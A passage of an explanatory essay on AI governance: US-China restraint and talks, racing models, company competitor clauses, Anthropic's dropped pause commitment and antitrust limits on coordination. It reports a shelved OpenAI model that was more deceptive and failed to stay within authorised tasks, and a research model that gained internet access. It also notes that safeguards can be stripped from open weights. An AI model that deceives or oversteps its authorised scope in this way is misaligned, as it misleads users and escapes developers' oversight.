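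Dodge and Hochberg also think China wants rules because it is behind, and a slowdown that only the leader observed would help it catch up. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which they see as an attempt to write the rules and get access to Western technology. They point to President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953, which spread civilian nuclear knowledge that some countries later used for weapons.

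Finally, they call it a mistake to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, according to a footnote. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as it can and deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise. They cite estimates that such controls would have a half-life of five to ten years.

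A simple limit could bind the United States and China unequally. If the United States had seven times as much computing power as China, a cap on training runs at twice China's maximum would hold back only the Americans. A freeze on new chips would instead preserve the American lead, and China would surely refuse it. Because the terms of an agreement decide whom it favours, the risk of an unequal limit is a reason to bargain hard over those terms.

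Dodge and Hochberg's claim about inspections fits badly with their own policy. If chips, computing power and electricity can't be inspected or capped, it is hard to see how Washington could keep them from China. They acknowledge that chips leak through the current export controls and want much stricter enforcement. But a treaty might let inspectors into Chinese data centres, which export controls alone can't do.

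The historical record is more mixed than they suggest. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme supports their view, but the treaty it violated had no inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had very intrusive inspections, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. The United States later accused Russia of breaking that treaty too, and withdrew in 2019. Chinese officials can in turn point out that the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after three years, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was observing its limits.

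### Restraint without an agreement

Patell and Guest consider what a leading state could do alone. They worry that China or another adversary might attack the United States to stop it from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They use "restraint" to mean convincing others that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could, though it could still develop AI. The aim is to protect Americans from a preventive war.

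Two problems make such a promise hard to believe. AI might make the United States so powerful that today's penalties would no longer matter. US intentions might also change, because a new president could take office or the same president could become more ambitious with more power.

Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal, meaning actions that are supposed to be believable because they cost something:

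| Signal | Example | Would it stop a state that secretly wants to dominate? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break | Only if the embarrassment costs more than domination is worth |
| Sunk cost | Money already spent on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | No, because the money is gone either way |
| Instalment cost | The same spending, continued every year | No, because it pays either way |
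| Reducible cost | Assets left with a third party, which keeps them if the state breaks its word | Only if the assets are worth more than domination |

If an ambitious state values domination at 100 and would lose 30 by breaking a promise not to dominate, it gains 70 by breaking the promise. Requiring it to spend 30 beforehand doesn't help, since it would spend that to avoid an attack and then dominate anyway. A deposit of 120, forfeited if it broke the promise, would change its choice. But no politician would hand over so much, and a state powerful enough to dominate its rivals might take the deposit back.

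One version of the deposit looks more practical. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, and mechanisms that would disable American data centres after an American first strike. They accept that the United States is very unlikely to adopt any of these measures today. An enemy would also have a strong incentive to trick the sensors used to detect an attack.

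The nearer-term measures are weaker but more realistic. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that define how an AI system should behave. But users can often get around such rules, and anyone with the model's weights can cheaply remove them. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert operations. The wording would need care. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-run attack might not meet either condition.

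Such measures can work even if they only partly convince an adversary. Suppose the adversary would lose 40 by attacking now and 100 if the United States later dominated it. It attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 40%. If it sees a 60% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and an 80% chance that it would then use that advantage, the chance of domination is 48%, so it attacks. If the measures lower the second figure to 60%, the chance of domination falls to 36%, and the adversary waits.

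If China were in the lead, it would find some of these methods harder to use, because it has no independent legislature to restrain its leaders and no free press to embarrass them. It could reassure others by publishing its best models, as Chinese companies often do, since a state can hardly dominate with a system that everyone has, but foreigners would still wonder whether it was withholding better ones.

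### What Washington and Beijing have done

The United States and China have mostly pursued crisis communication. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the Trump administration agreed to new talks on AI safety. Former American officials argued that these talks would help Washington learn more about China's progress and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Beijing could want the talks to learn the same about the United States.

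In September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents, at a Manhattan meeting that did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the first AI dialogue as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the White House a few days later, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). They still agreed to create the alert channel and continue the dialogue.

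On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. This would be a modest step towards Belfield's first clause, because governments can't require a safety test until they agree on how to run it. Comparing methods would not commit either government to delay a model that fails.

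The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit comes closer to Belfield's second clause. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. Compliance would be very hard to verify, since an outsider can't see whether a person or a machine approved an attack. At the summit, the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

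An alert channel could prevent mistaken retaliation if, for example, an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test. But it would work only if officials were willing to use it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly and colleagues therefore want the two governments to develop a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

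Competition over chips continued throughout the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries, AsiaOne reported. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as a test of the improved relationship. Bessent said the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Access to chips is probably the most valuable thing Washington can offer Beijing in return for accepting real limits on AI.

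## What companies do when a competitor deploys first

A company whose competitor deploys first has fewer options than a government. It can't lawfully sabotage the competitor's system, steal its weights or threaten force. It may also have to decide sooner, because customers can leave within weeks. But a company can ask a government to make rules for everyone, whereas rival states have no higher authority to ask.

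Suppose a company is building a flaw-finding model and wants three more months to finish filters that block requests to attack other people's computers. A competitor then releases an equally capable model without such filters. The company can respond in five ways:

- It can match the release, launching at once and finishing the filters later.
- It can hold its own standard and accept the lost sales.
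- It can compete on safety, by persuading customers that the safer model is worth waiting for.
- It can coordinate with competitors, as far as competition law allows.
- It can ask for rules that bind every developer.

How much a company loses by waiting depends on how fast its customers leave. Over 13 weeks, it loses about 12% of its customers if 1% of those remaining leave each week, and about half if 5% do. Managers have to guess the rate in the first few days. Their government may prefer a different choice, since the facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that companies' interests were hard to align with those of their countries.

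Google responded to OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 by releasing a chatbot of its own. It already had one, LaMDA, but had kept it from the general public, partly to protect its reputation. *The New York Times* reported that Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks, and later that the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Google announced the new chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The error harmed shareholders more than the public, but the company that made it was rich and had been cautious until a competitor released a chatbot.

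### Why competitors take less care

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this pressure. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the result as a race to the bottom, because each developer that cuts safety encourages the others to do the same. The model works as follows:

1. Each of n developers has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, m.
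2. Each chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows development, so a developer's score is its capability minus its care.
3. The highest score wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its system is safe. If the system isn't safe, there is a disaster.
4. A safe winner gets 1, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a competitor wins safely, a loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, developers consider a competitor's safe success as bad as a disaster.

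The care that the winner takes depends on what the developers know. In each case it can't exceed 1:

| What each developer knows | Winner's care |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | m ÷ (n × e) |
| Only its own capability | c ÷ (1 + e × (n − 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Lead over the runner-up ÷ e |

Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is 1.5 and the runner-up's is 1, and that enmity is 1. The runner-up gains nothing from a safe win by the leader, so it is willing to cut its care to zero, which gives it a score of 1. The leader can then set its care no higher than 0.5 without losing, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

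If capabilities can be anywhere from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is:

| What each developer knows | 2 developers | 3 developers | 5 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Here developers take less care when they have more competitors or more knowledge, and more care when enmity is lower. If two developers know everything, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 42% to 23%. OpenAI's charter promises to assist a project that is close to success, which could have this effect if competitors made similar promises and everyone believed them.

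Adding a competitor can sometimes reduce the risk. If enmity is only 0.2 and each developer knows only its own capability, adding a third developer to a race between two lowers the risk from 12% to about 9%, because the winner is more likely to be very capable and able to win while being careful.

The result about knowledge also does not hold in every model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace. The results probably differ because Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's developers choose only once, so they mainly use knowledge of a competitor's progress to judge how much care they must give up to win. Companies that release an AI model every few months can also use that knowledge to check whether a competitor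 is keeping its word.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants who fell behind turned to unsafe development, which fits part of the model. However, a company's managers have more to lose than the participants did, including from an accident.

### Can safety attract customers?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes his company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told Huamani and Chan in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that people tolerate significant AI failures but not commercial airline crashes.

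Airline passengers, however, are themselves at risk when a plane is unsafe. The filters in the example protect banks and power stations that may not be the company's customers, so buyers have little reason to pay extra for them. They are more likely to pay for a model that doesn't leak their data or delete their files. Competition on safety should therefore work better against failures that hurt the buyer than against misuse that hurts someone else.

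Companies copy each other's safety policies. Anthropic was the first to publish a framework that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it needs, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Several companies now state in their frameworks what they may do if a competitor is less careful.

### The competitor clauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 includes a clause for cases where another developer has a system with dangerous capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI writes, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it still used the framework to judge its Astra model on 1 September,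 in its *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was the least specific. In it, Google described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google has since revised the framework.

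| Developer | What it may do | What it requires first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lower its safeguards against one kind of danger | Rigorous confirmation of the competitor's conduct, no meaningful increase in overall risk, a public announcement, and safeguards still stronger than the competitor's |
| Anthropic | Proceed although the industry's systems pose a high risk | A comparison with competitors, an account of the benefits and of its efforts to get regulation, and approval by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if the comparison plays a major role |
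| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Let its adoption of protocols depend on other developers | No comparable list of conditions |

Anthropic also makes promises that depend on what its competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

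OpenAI and Anthropic treat uncertainty about competitors differently. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after confirming that a competitor is careless. Anthropic's promises to delay bind it only once it confirms that it is well ahead or that all its competitors are careful. If neither company can tell what a secretive competitor is doing, OpenAI's safeguards remain in force, while Anthropic's promises to delay don't apply. Anthropic would still have its own planned safeguards, and it says it would strongly consider pausing even when its policy doesn't require it.

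### Does one careless release lower every standard?

The argument for competitor clauses is that a company can't reduce total risk much by holding back alone. If criminals can already download an equally good model without filters, the company's filters will stop few attacks. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

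This reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal needs only one model and will choose the least protected, but each badly controlled system is an additional danger. Suppose a careless company has a 5% chance of losing control of its model and a careful one has a 1% chance. If the chances are independent, at least one company loses control about 6% of the time. If the careful company relaxes its precautions and its chance also rises to 5%, the chance that at least one loses control rises to nearly 10%.

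The objection is that if every company has a clause letting it weaken its safeguards after a competitor's release, one careless release can lower every company's standard. Suppose OpenAI and four other companies each have filters that block 90% of harmful requests, and a sixth company releases a similar model whose filters block 40%. On its own, OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must stay stronger than the competitor's would let it drop to 41%, and the other four could do the same if they had similar clauses. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is stricter. But each company would judge only its own effect, and five increases that each seem negligible may add up to a meaningful one.

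Anyone can cheaply strip the safeguards from a strong open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, so a company needs almost no safeguards to be "more protective" than that. OpenAI nevertheless strengthened its safeguards for Astra, which it judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing needs.

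A competitor clause would be safer if a company that wanted to lower a safeguard had to show that the safeguard was no longer useful, not just that a competitor lacked it. An outside reviewer could check this before the company made the change. Anthropic requires outside review of its risk reports only when they cover highly capable models and leave out significant information, or when its trust asks for it.

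### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptably low. Anthropic then replaced this rule with its present, less strict approach.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that total risk depends on all developers. One executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. Anthropic also cited the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

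The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments. Trust matters in practice because a promise to hold back influences competitors only if they expect the company to keep it when doing so hurts the company. Anthropic dropped this promise before that happened. The company writes that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

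On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. The signatories include Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to their newsletter, *AISN #86*.

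Anthropic's defence is partly convincing, because a company that stops alone doesn't stop its competitors. But *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was in the lead by September. A leader can slow down with less risk of being left behind, and its decisions affect how fast its competitors feel they must go. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead reflects this, but it may never apply if several companies stay within a few months of each other.

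### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Despite this competition, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, having planned to release it in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

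OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer.

This is good evidence that a leading company can miss a planned release and keep competing, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold its standard for a year while losing customers. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be careful, because a model that deceives its users is a poor product, and it had legal and political reasons after the Hugging Face break-in. The decision did not test its competitor clause, because OpenAI was responding to its own model's failures.

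### Coordinating within competition law

In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to improve AI more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began exploring a standards body modelled on the one American brokers use to regulate themselves (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

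On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

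Under competition law, a company can delay a product on its own, but competitors that agree on a delay may be restricting competition illegally, even if their motives are good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

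Courts have reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting guilt. AI companies could likewise agree on a "safe" pace that mainly protects their profits.

Sharing test methods and warnings about dangerous behaviour is much less risky than agreeing on release dates. A company can also announce what it will do if others are careful, as Anthropic has done, and let them decide for themselves. Even such an announcement could attract regulators' attention if it looked like an invitation to restrict supply.

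AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators nevertheless tried to add an exemption to a defence bill.

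Companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. One position in a debate published in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is that existing law can recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation. A company with a specific plan could request a business review, in which the US Justice Department gives its view of the plan beforehand. This would be slower than acting at once, but it would give officials a particular agreement to examine instead of a general promise to be responsible.

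### Asking for rules

A government can set a common standard without relying on competitors to agree. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to combine collective action among developers with measures that change developers' incentives and help monitor them. Amodei proposed principles for legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Rules would solve the main problem in the flaw-finding example, because the careless competitor would also have to install filters. But they would probably come too late for that release, and the White House accord that several companies signed in September is voluntary. A national law would also leave out some foreign developers, especially those whose models people can download and run privately.

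Large companies may also ask for rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends half. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by applying the rules only to models with dangerous capabilities. They can also ask companies that want a rule whether they already follow it.
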